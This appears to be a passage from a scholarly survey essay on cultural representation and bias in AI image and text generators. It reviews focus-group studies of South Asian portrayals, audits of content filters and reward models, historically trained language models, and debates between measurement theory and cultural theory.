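In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues used Hall's concept to analyse how people judged pictures from image generators. They recruited 36 participants who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well through their lives or work. Seventeen were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each participant attended two 90-minute group discussions. In the first, they talked about good and bad portrayals in the media, and afterwards suggested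 prompts. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and gave each to two of four image generators. In the second discussion, participants looked at pictures from four or five prompts and explained what the generators had done well and badly.

One of the three kinds of failure participants identified was that the generators sometimes did not recognise a subject. Although the generators could easily imitate Monet, their pictures of Heer and Ranjha, the lovers in a famous story from rural Punjab, showed only a man, whom one participant described as a stereotypical north Indian monarch.

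The generators also had cultural and regional defaults. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced churches that looked American. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh noticed that "South Asian" families looked Indian, and a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced pictures with Hindi text instead of Bengali. Indian participants pointed out that "Indian" often meant upper-caste and north Indian.

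The third failure was repeating familiar tropes, such as poverty, exotic colours and Muslims whose whole lives seem to revolve around the mosque. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets and rickshaws. A Pakistani participant said the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing.

This interpretive study does not estimate how often the generators fail. Participants saw only four pictures per prompt, and the first discussion had already drawn their attention to bad portrayals. They all spoke English, and Qadri and colleagues suspect that many were urban and upper-class. The theory let the researchers connect a picture of a dusty street with a long history of similar pictures, including Orientalist ones. But the participants objected to India's dominance as well as the West's, which a simple contrast between East and West would miss.

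Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) also studied image generators, with English prompts, in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*. They held five focus groups with people from different Indian subcultures and identified exoticism and cultural misappropriation as harms. The two studies make it less likely that the complaints came only from one group of participants, though both concern South Asia and generators from 2024 or earlier.

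Not all of this carries over to text. A picture of a family has to show some clothes, faces and surroundings, while a story can leave them out. An image generator may also fail to draw a jacket that a language model can describe accurately. Defaults and tropes carry over much better. The pictures of Peshawar showed poverty, and models similarly gave many Arab characters a "poor and modest family" in the stories that Naous and colleagues collected. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI-written stories represent Indian cultures, which is a more direct test of how far the problems extend to text.

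Rida Qadri and colleagues later generalized from such work in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). They argue that "thin" evaluations alone cannot measure cultural representation, and that researchers should also use interpretive methods and reconsider whose expertise counts. Their position is compatible with measurement and builds partly on Jacobs and Wallach's work on validity.

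Some participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), another study of image generators, were more suspicious of numbers. They worried that developers could "rig" an assessment by relying on scores that do not reflect how a community feels. That worry is reasonable, but developers could also rig a focus group by choosing people who like their product. Publishing how they chose the group would help guard against this.

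### Whose reading settles a dispute

Members of a community often disagree about a portrayal. In *Back to the Communities*, a participant from Lebanon thought the generated pictures reflected existing realities, while one from Britain found them harmful because they resembled the pictures aid organisations have long distributed. Both could be right, since a picture can be accurate and still belong to a harmful regime of representation.

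In the study of South Asia, participants' caste affected what they noticed. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, objected that pictures of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but none of its songs or dances. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali, the pictures showed an upper-caste celebration. Only participants from oppressed castes described these problems in depth. If just one of the 13 Indian participants had objected, a vote would have shown 8 per cent support for the complaint, and an average score would have almost completely hidden it.

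One alternative is to defer to the people a portrayal affects most. This gives weight to those who know the problem from experience, but it does not settle disagreements among them. Dalits, for example, differ by region, gender and class, and Qadri and colleagues warn that ever finer categories would still hide differences.

Members of a community may also lack the knowledge that a particular question requires. *Knowing Is Not Telling* examines nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, known as the Akha in Thailand. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 open questions about each people in English and Chinese, and separate yes-or-no questions about the same facts. GPT-5.1 reduced a cross-border identity to a single national one in 10.1 per cent of its English answers, and DeepSeek did so in 62.6 per cent of its Chinese answers.

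Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason models give incomplete accounts of a cross-border identity. On a scale from 4 to 12, where higher scores mean a fuller account, open answers averaged 8.50 when the model answered the matching yes-or-no question correctly and 8.35 when it did not. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection when asked an open question about that culture. DeepSeek's yes-or-no answers were less stable than GPT-5.1's, but three other models also showed no significant relationship between getting the facts right and giving a fuller account.

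Another model scored all the answers, and one person for each community checked a sample. The researchers first accepted checkers who were either members of the community or trained in ethnology, but they required both after finding that members did not always know about ties across the border. The checkers still had to score answers against reference cards that the lead researcher had compiled from scholarly sources. A Hani person who thinks of herself mainly as Chinese might prefer an answer that would score lower against those cards.

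The study's scoring draws more on the idea of "methodological nationalism" than on Hall. Methodological nationalism is the habit in social science of treating countries as the natural units of society. The idea affects the measurement because a test that used country as a proxy for culture could not detect this problem. The map of survey values, for instance, has no position for a people who live in both China and Thailand.

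Many disputes are easier to handle if researchers separate questions that need different evidence. Someone who reads Bengali can tell whether the text in a picture is in the wrong language, and researchers can use a large sample to measure how often this happens. But neither method can settle whether a picture of Dalit life is demeaning. There, researchers can publish each group's judgments and reasons instead of merging them into a single score. Developers still have to choose what a model does when a prompt doesn't specify a culture. Some participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested showing a range of cultures, which is easy with four pictures but harder with one short story.

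### Whether outputs change readers' views

The evidence so far concerns what models produce and what people think of it. Many of the arguments about harm also assume that portrayals change people's beliefs. George Gerbner tried to test this by surveying heavy and light television viewers. His surveys were based on cultivation theory, which holds that years of viewing bring people's picture of the world closer to the one on the screen. For example, his team asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to choose one in ten, the answer closer to life on television.

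Critics replied that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald reported that Toronto residents in areas with more crime watched more television and were more afraid. Once they took the neighbourhood into account, most of the relationship between viewing and fear disappeared. A year later, the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used and found that people who watched no television were often more fearful than light viewers.

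Gerbner's team replied that averages could hide television's influence if it drew different groups towards the same views, an effect they called mainstreaming. Hirsch objected that such revisions made the theory very hard to refute. Later reviews of many studies found an average correlation of about 0.1 between watching television and holding beliefs that match what it portrays. This correlation is small and does not by itself show that television caused the beliefs.

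Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of people. Tao and colleagues cite one by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. This is good evidence that a model can influence opinions in the short term. But the participants were writing with the model's help, not just reading its output, and the subject was not a social group.

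*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that suggestions from an AI assistant made Indian users' writing more like that of Americans. This resembles mainstreaming, although people can change how they write without changing what they believe.

An experiment on internet searches comes closer to measuring the effect of portrayals. In 2024 Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported that Americans who looked up occupations through an image search afterwards associated them more strongly with one gender than people who looked them up in text. The experiment used search results rather than language model output, and because pictures and text had different effects, the effects of generated images may not carry over to stories.

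A survey comparing heavy and light chatbot users would have the same weakness as Gerbner's, because the two groups probably differ in age, education and work. Researchers could instead assign people at random to assistants with different cultural defaults for several months, then ask what they believe about the groups portrayed. Following Hall's model, they could also record how people interpreted the text, since someone who recognises a stereotype may reject it. The participants should include members of the groups portrayed. One Pakistani participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues feared that without better portrayals "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are", and an experiment on American readers alone could not test whether that happens.

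## Explaining where a model's bias comes from

A developer who wants to change how a model writes about a group needs to know where the current pattern came from. Quantitative researchers usually look for its source in the stages of building a model, while cultural theorists and historians look to the societies that produced the training text and the companies that profit from it.

### Following a pattern through the stages

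Suppose a researcher counts the share of cooks who are women at four points. It is 60 per cent in the raw corpus (*c*), 57 per cent after filtering (*f*), 66 per cent in stories by the pretrained model (*b*) and 54 per cent in stories by the finished model (*o*). If the standard is parity, the finished model is 4 points away from it, and the gap breaks down like this:

*o* − 50 = (*c* − 50) + (*f* − *c*) + (*b* − *f*) + (*o* − *b*) = 10 − 3 + 9 − 12 = 4

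These figures are invented, but they show that a small bias in a finished model can result from large changes that nearly cancel out. The sum shows at which stages the share changed, but not the independent effect of each stage, because a different filter would also change what the model learns in pretraining.

Published studies tend to measure only one or two of the four points. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, cite an image-captioning example with measurements of two of them, the corpus and the trained model. In one dataset, 58 per cent of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention a woman, and models trained on it predicted a woman 63 per cent of the time.

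A small share of unclear pictures is enough to produce such an increase. A captioning model has to choose one answer for each picture, and when it cannot tell whether the person is a man or a woman, "woman" is more likely to be right. If the model recognises the person's gender in a share *q* of the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest, it will predict a woman in 0.58*q* + (1 − *q*) of all the pictures. This comes to 63 per cent when *q* is 0.88, which means that 12 per cent of the pictures are unclear.

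Elsafoury and Abercrombie partly blame the training objective, which they describe as predicting the most probable next word. But in pretraining, a language model does best when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies in the corpus, so perfect pretraining would leave a 58 per cent share at 58 per cent. The share can still rise later, when a program uses the probabilities to choose words. At temperature *T*, two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* come up in the ratio *p*^(1/*T*) to (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). At a temperature of 0.5, 58 per cent becomes 66 per cent. But temperature made little difference to the gender of animal characters in the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, so it cannot explain every imbalance.

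### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Before pretraining, developers use filters to remove obscene, hateful or low-quality text. After release, many also use guardrails, which are separate programs that check what users and models write. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two are classifiers that score a sentence for toxicity or abuse. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic project.

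The table gives the percentage of sentences that four of these systems flagged, according to whom the sentence mentions.

| Group mentioned | Sexual-word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

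The percentages do not quite establish Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that the systems erase marginalised groups, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group, all because of the sexual-word list, and 1,000 of 10,000 about another, half because of that list. The list's rate is then 100 per cent for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, yet it removes five times as many sentences about the second. To show which group loses more text, the researchers would need rates calculated over all the sentences that mention each group. The figure for Central Americans needs particular caution, since a region could enter the analysis with as few as 50 sentences, and a single kind of website might supply most of them.

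The audit gives better evidence that the filters ignore context. They flagged a passage of music criticism about a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the 1970s, and one flagged a medical explanation of how doctors examine warts. Lauren Klein points out in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that filtering text with a list of banned words also removes writing that criticises those words or tries to reclaim them. She cites Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, who found that the quality filter for GPT-3's training text favoured writing associated with high socioeconomic status.

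Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that guardrails flagged. These rates probably overstate how often filters are wrong in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students' reasons also show that the standard for removing text is unsettled. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the advertisements treated women as commodities, but keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

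### What post-training suppresses and what it leaves

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to score replies. They then train the language model towards replies with high scores, so any preference in the reward model can spread to the language model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on StereoSet. Twelve significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred anti-stereotypes. On race, seven preferred stereotypes, while the seven ranked highest on a standard test of reward models preferred anti-stereotypes. Developers who adopt the highest-ranked reward models may therefore reduce stereotypes about race while reinforcing those about gender, although StereoSet's faulty sentence pairs make the exact counts uncertain.

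A more direct way to isolate the effect of post-training is to run the same test on a model before and after it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) includes this comparison, using BOLD, a set of sentence openings for a model to complete. The scores in the table measure how favourable the completions about Islam and atheism were compared with those about Christianity. A negative score means less favourable.

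| Model | Islam, before | Islam, after | Atheism, before | Atheism, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.72 | −0.88 |
| Llama 8B | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| Llama 70B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.82 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 8B | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.77 | −1.02 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The gap shrank for Islam in all five models and grew for atheism in all five, though only slightly in the Llama models. Atheism may score low partly because text about it contains many denials that a rating program could rate as hostile, but that would not explain why the gap grew. A plausible reason is that developers look for hostility to Muslims but seldom for hostility to atheists. Prejudice against African American English also survived post-training.

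Comparisons like these need access to the intermediate versions of a model. To separate the effect of a filter, researchers also need the text from before and after filtering, and ideally two models that differ only in which version of the text they were trained on. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Many other companies release a model's internal numbers but not its training text, and the makers of the strongest commercial models release neither. For those models, outsiders can measure only *o* in the equation above. A model that scores 54 might have learned from nearly balanced text, or from very unbalanced text whose effect was corrected in post-training, and these two kinds of model could behave quite differently on a question the developers had not anticipated.

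### Five centuries of prejudice as an explanation

Elsafoury and Abercrombie accept the technical account of the stages but argue that each stage has social causes. They follow the anthropologist Robert Sussman, who traced the idea of race from the Spanish Inquisition's persecution of Jews for "impurity of blood" through eugenics to twentieth-century claims about intelligence. They trace the treatment of the male body as the standard back to Aristotle, and they connect modern homophobia to the moral codes that European colonisers imposed on other societies. On this view, a corpus contains prejudice because the people who wrote it lived in societies shaped by these histories.

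The same histories influence who builds models and under what conditions. The people who label training data often earn very little per item, which gives them a reason to work fast and rely on first impressions. They may have only "male" and "female" to choose from, even when the text is about a nonbinary person, and they usually have no way to report the problem to the designer. An engineer would record the result as label error, while Elsafoury and Abercrombie would also ask why the labellers had so little say.

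Research on the sources of language model bias draws on two books about institutions and markets. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble reported that a Google search for "black girls" had returned mostly pornography. Noble argued that people mistake a search engine for a public library, when it is an advertising business whose results reflect what is profitable. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin used the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequalities while appearing more objective than the systems they replace. The phrase refers to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South.

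Even a true history of prejudice helps explain a particular model only if it predicts results that the technical account leaves open. The technical account predicts that a model will roughly reproduce the patterns in its corpus, but not which groups those patterns will disadvantage. The historical account predicts that systems with different makers and methods will tend to disadvantage the same groups. The audit of filters gives this some support, since all three guardrails flagged more sentences about women and transgender people. But they flagged fewer about Western Asia, which includes most of the Arab countries of the Middle East, and this is hard to reconcile with a simple prediction from the history of Orientalism.

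The historical account also predicts that prejudice will outlast changes in technology. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested 11 models on stereotypes from African countries and found that those released in 2023 and 2024 were at least as biased as those from 2019 to 2022. The covert stereotypes about speakers of African American English, which Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) dates to before the civil rights era, seem even more persistent. These findings fit the historical account, but the technical account can explain them too, because successive models learn from much of the same text.

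Noble's argument about markets suggests a sharper test. If companies correct a bias mainly when it threatens their reputation or sales, models should improve after bad publicity, and improve most for the groups and languages that attract it. Researchers could compare the dates of news stories with changes between versions of a model. Reward models split evenly on race but consistently favor gender stereotypes, which may be a sign of such selective attention. If biases that nobody had complained about declined just as fast, that would count against Noble's explanation.

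Elsafoury and Abercrombie's own scheme is harder to test. They name five underlying causes of bias: a lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. They find a lack of context behind every stage they discuss, so identifying that cause does not help a developer decide which stage to change.

### Meaning without an author

Most people who contribute to a biased model do not intend it to be biased. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's theory of language explains how a text can carry prejudice anyway. In lectures published in 1916, he argued that the value of a word depends on its contrasts with other words. English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, while French uses "mouton" for both, so "sheep" and "mouton" have different values even when they refer to the same animal. Saussure distinguished *langue*, the shared system of contrasts, from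 *parole*, what somebody says on a particular occasion. Speakers inherit the system and can say very little without using it.

Barthes argued in *The Death of the Author* (1967) that writers assemble a text from earlier writing and that its meaning forms in the reader, so a critic cannot settle the meaning by finding out what the author intended. Two years later, Foucault described the author as a *function*, the role that an author's name plays in how people classify and interpret texts. For example, people read a letter differently if they learn that a famous novelist wrote it.

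Suppose a hospital administrator reports that "two doctors and a lady doctor" attended a patient. The administrator may only want to record who was there and may admire all three, but the contrast still makes men the unmarked norm. Similarly, a company cannot refute a charge of bias by showing that nobody intended its model to write such phrases, and a biased phrase does not prove that anybody was malicious.

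In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) argues that language models support this view of language, because they imitate a large body of writing instead of an individual mind, yet produce text that people can use and understand. However, he notes that a model that merely continues text works badly as an assistant until it is trained to distinguish its own words from the user's, so even with this technology, developers had to recreate something like Foucault's author-function. He also says that none of this shows that language models are beneficial.

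The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue the opposite in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They hold that when people communicate through language, meaning depends on the speaker's intentions and on each person's idea of what the other is thinking. A language model has no such intentions and joins sequences of words according to how they occurred in its training text. Readers supply the meaning out of habit. Klein and colleagues (2026) likewise begin their list of eight claims with the claim that models make words but people make meaning.

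In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature, calls this kind of argument "remainder humanism", the habit of conceding that machines can do something and then insisting that people do it better or more truly. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby says that Bender retreats to the speaker's intent as the essence of language once machines can write fluently. He thinks instead that language is a system whose parts get their meaning from the whole, and that language models have captured much of that system. Manley describes the book as making the same charge against research on AI bias and ethics.

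Weatherby's criticism fits some of this research better than the rest. An association test compares how a model treats two groups, which doesn't require assuming that people use language more truly than machines. The criticism would apply to someone who thinks machines introduce bias into otherwise unbiased human speech. Few cultural theorists believe that, and the evidence from corpora contradicts it.

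Underwood's evidence also supports less than the title of his essay suggests. The success of language models shows that patterns in text are enough to produce fluent writing, but it does not show that people's intentions are irrelevant to what they mean, just as a chess program's victories do not show how people play chess.

Underwood's 2021 essay *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* makes the more modest argument that historians have no reason to dismiss a text merely because a model assembled it, since they regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, genres and ruins that no single author planned.

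The two sides disagree less about bias than it seems, because both allow for harm that nobody intended. Barthes also held that readers make meaning, and Bender and colleagues warn that text without intentions behind it can spread prejudice. The two sides differ more over what to study. Someone who locates meaning in the system of language can learn a lot by analysing a model's output, while someone who locates it in people also has to study how readers understand that output.

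### Models that learn from a single period

If a prejudice arose at a particular time, a model trained only on earlier text should not have it. In a 2021 essay, Underwood suggested training models on text from different periods to compare their perspectives. Word embeddings trained on each decade already allow this comparison for associations between words, but a language model can also write whole passages. Researchers have recently built several language models for historical periods.

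*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on text from the web. In 1966, *U.S. News & World Report* praised Chinese Americans as quietly successful. Comparing the two models could help test whether that stereotype developed after 1930. If it did, the twin should associate Chinese Americans with quiet success much more than talkie does. Levine and colleagues have not published a comparison of the models' biases. Some differences would also come from the kind of text rather than its date, because the twin learned from web pages while talkie learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

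Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on texts from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of its corpus comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Some later text also got in. The researchers traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a late volume of a series that the catalogue dated by its first year. Such leaks seem to be rare, as the model correctly explained and dated only about 0.1 per cent of the post-1913 events they tested. But it did so for only 6.2 per cent of the earlier events, so it may have been trained on other later text that it cannot recall. Luo and colleagues add that modern social values are harder to detect than modern facts, which is a serious problem for research on prejudice.

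Post-training can also introduce modern values. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to teach talkie to answer questions, but then had a current Claude model judge its replies. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source, apart from a short list of grammatical words. A model without post-training is the safest choice for testing historical prejudice.

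In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) used models of this kind, trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, and tested the largest directly for prejudice. When Kocur asked it about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it described a building that collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince. He then gave it 2,577 neutral document openings that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model named such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 per cent). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced.

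Three out of 32 is about 9 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent. This would mean that between 0.4 and 3 per cent of all the neutral continuations were prejudiced. Kocur did not run the same test on a modern Polish model, so the result does not show whether prejudice has declined. Automated judges would not have resolved this either, since five of them produced rates that differed by a factor of 6.3 on a similar set of continuations. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model produced the period's stock figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote in the style of a demographic report and invented contradictory numbers of Jews. Both continuations are antisemitic, but a test for insults alone might miss the second.

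Like embeddings made from old books, even a perfect period model would represent only the printed record. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent the past, warns that a model of texts may not represent the minds of the people who wrote them. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters talkie adopts tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, often in London. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who are building period models in Zurich, acknowledge that archives and digitisation can reproduce colonial hierarchies. The training periods are also very long. A corpus from 1700 to 1913 includes both defences of the slave trade and books by people born after abolition, so a single model trained on it cannot show how abolition changed the way people wrote about race.

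### Whether the two explanations compete

The technical and historical explanations compete only when they are meant to explain the same contrast. In the captioning example, a historian can use housework, advertising and the habits of photographers to explain why women appear in 58 per cent of the kitchen captions instead of 50 per cent. That history does not explain why the model predicted 63 per cent instead of 58, which depends on how it handles unclear pictures. The historical explanation could be wrong even if the technical one is right.

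Explaining some results takes both machine learning and cultural theory. For example, if further research confirmed that the sexual-word list removes an unusually large share of text about transgender people, the immediate cause might be that much of the web's writing about them is pornographic and contains the listed words. A researcher following Noble would then ask who pays for such pages and why they are so much more common than ordinary writing by transgender people. A better filter could keep the existing ordinary writing in the training data, but it could not add writing that was never published.

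The explanations imply conflicting remedies. Elsafoury and Abercrombie argue that the only way to fix bias in language technology is to address the social problems behind it and bring social scientists into the work. The survival of gender in "neutralised" embeddings and the persistence of prejudice against dialect support this view. The smaller gap for Islam after post-training is evidence against it, since the societies that produced the text had not changed between the two measurements. This evidence is weak because it covers only how favourably the models wrote about Islam when it was named explicitly. A stronger test would measure whether the improvement also appears in decisions about people whose names or speech suggest that they are Muslim. If it did, and if it lasted in later models, engineers would have removed a bias without first removing its historical cause.

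## Arguments for and against joining the two literatures

Some results need both a technical and a historical explanation, but the researchers who supply each explanation could work separately and read each other's publications. The best argument for working together comes from measurement theory. Building a measure includes a step that many quantitative researchers skip and cultural theorists know how to do.

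### Measurement theory as a bridge

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. A *background concept* covers everything people mean by a word such as "stereotype". Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition, the *systematised concept*, before they build *instruments*, such as instructions for human coders, to obtain *measurements*. Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. The crowdworkers who wrote sentences for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

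Writing a better definition requires knowledge of what people have meant by the word and where those meanings conflict, but no programming. Stuart Hall's account of stereotyping provides much of that knowledge.

A poor definition can also make an accurate program misleading. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If two people commit the same offence but the police patrol only one of their streets, only one may count as having reoffended. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values, and that presenting them as mathematics excludes the people the systems affect.

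Theory can also help researchers check a measure after they build it. A measure has *discriminant validity* if its results differ from those of measures of other things. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing scores for demeaning text with scores for merely hostile text. Patricia Hill Collins's work on controlling images predicts where the two should differ, because one such image, the "mammy", is demeaning but affectionate. If a measure of controlling images gives high scores only to hostile sentences, it is measuring something else.

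Researchers can define unfairness without cultural theory. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), for example, takes its definition from fair equality of chances, an idea about when people's prospects may justly differ.

### A taxonomy of harms from speech act theory

The most detailed example so far is *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research. They start from J. L. Austin's theory that people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is both a string of words (the *locution*) and a request (the *illocution*), and it may result in somebody passing the salt (a *perlocutionary effect*). Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as illocutions, and the harm as a perlocutionary effect.

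They define each act by how it treats similarity and difference. A stereotyping act presents members of a group as alike in some trait and unlike outsiders, and treats that trait as a sign of genuine membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is somehow less authentic. A demeaning act, such as claiming that a group is riddled with disease, also sets the group apart and lowers its standing, but doesn't make the trait a test of authentic membership. An erasing act denies or blurs differences that matter, for example by asking whether two groups aren't basically the same.

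The taxonomy then divides these acts into 36 patterns, of which four are stereotyping, 20 are demeaning and 12 are erasing. One demeaning pattern is "glorifies", and its example is calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity". The "resilience" that GPT-4 attributed to Black women would probably fit this pattern too.

Separating acts from effects clears up some confusion in earlier work. A 2021 list of representational harms by Su Lin Blodgett includes reduced participation in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that this is an effect on people, so researchers could not measure it by analysing a model's output and would have to study people's behaviour over time.

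One part of the theory makes harm too easy to prove. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as the model produces it, because the output reproduces a representation of that hierarchy. By this definition, a demeaning sentence does harm even if nobody reads it, and no evidence about readers could show otherwise. The separate claim that such sentences change beliefs can be tested.

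The taxonomy also applies only to single utterances, so it would miss the shortage of female animals in the gender audit. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover patterns spread across many outputs. They outline how to turn the taxonomy into instructions for coders but have not tested a finished instrument, so they have completed only the step from background concept to definition.

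### The objection that scores discard context

Literary critics usually begin with a particular object. Klein and colleagues give the example of *Constab Ballads* (1912) by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To interpret it, a scholar needs to be able to read McKay's version of a historical Jamaican dialect and to know Caribbean history, American literature and the tradition of dialect poetry. A program that scored the poems for "non-standard English" would use none of this knowledge.

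The objection about missing context holds for some claims. Counting the dialect words in a book of poems does not require knowing the book's history, but deciding whether the poems mock the people who speak that dialect does. Critical essays also leave out most of a book, so an omission matters only if the missing context could reverse the conclusion.

*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) measures dehumanising metaphors in 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. It takes seven metaphors from earlier qualitative research: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war. Each metaphor suggests a different remedy, since people build barriers against floods but exterminate vermin.

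The score has two parts. A language model counts the metaphorical words, *m*, in a tweet of *w* words, and an embedding compares the whole tweet with typical sentences for that metaphor, such as "they flood in":

score = *m* / ln(*w* + 1) + cosine similarity

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets 1 / ln 7 = 0.51 for the first part. Conservatives scored higher than liberals on all seven metaphors. But among liberals, those furthest left used more animal, vermin and parasite metaphors than moderates did.

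The score detects metaphors but not what writers are doing with them, so this result alone does not show that the far left dehumanises immigrants. Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each metaphor and found that some writers did use the metaphors straightforwardly. Others complained that the authorities "cage them like animals", quoted politicians to condemn them, or called their opponents, rather than immigrants, parasites.

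Reading alone would not have revealed the trend, so this study supports combining the methods more than abandoning the score. But Mendelsohn and Budak did not count how many of the high-scoring tweets were critical, so nobody knows how much of the trend would remain if those were excluded. They also argue that critics who repeat a metaphor may still reinforce it, but that claim would need evidence about readers.

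### The objection that theories conflict or cannot fail

A quantitative researcher who looks to cultural theory for a definition of erasure will find several. Corvi and colleagues count a text's failure to recognise a social group as erasure. Judith Butler would first ask how people came to be divided into those groups, so no single score can satisfy both approaches.

Researchers can reply by stating both definitions and measuring each. If the results agree, the theoretical dispute does not matter for that model. If they disagree, readers can see which conclusion depends on which theory, something they could not learn from a benchmark with no stated theory.

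A theory that cannot fail is a more serious problem. A critic might treat a poor migrant in a model's story as a stereotype, a rich one as an exception that confirms the stereotype, and a story without migrants as erasure. Every possible output then confirms the theory. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance what kind of story would count against it.

Experiments have already tested some theoretical claims. Mendelsohn and Budak review work in critical discourse analysis, the study of language and power, which holds that metaphors inherently have strong effects on society. The experimental results are mixed, and other researchers could not replicate some of them. In one experiment, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, but in another, metaphors that presented refugees as criminals pushed right-wing populist voters away from right-wing positions on immigration.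 The claim that such metaphors always persuade is therefore false. The narrower claim that they persuade unless people notice them is consistent with these results, though further experiments could disprove it.

Klein and colleagues might say that this misunderstands what a humanistic theory is for. They say such theories grow out of specific cases, put complex ideas into words, and deepen understanding instead of ending in a simple conclusion. Such a theory can help researchers decide where to look, but they should not claim a successful test as support for it unless they would have counted a failed test against it.

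### The dispute over Nan Z. Da's article

Literary scholars have already publicly debated whether counting and interpretation belong together. In 2019 Nan Z. Da published *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. She re-examined several well-known studies that used word counts and statistical models to support claims about literature, and reported technical mistakes in them. She also argued that the field's results were either obvious or not robust.

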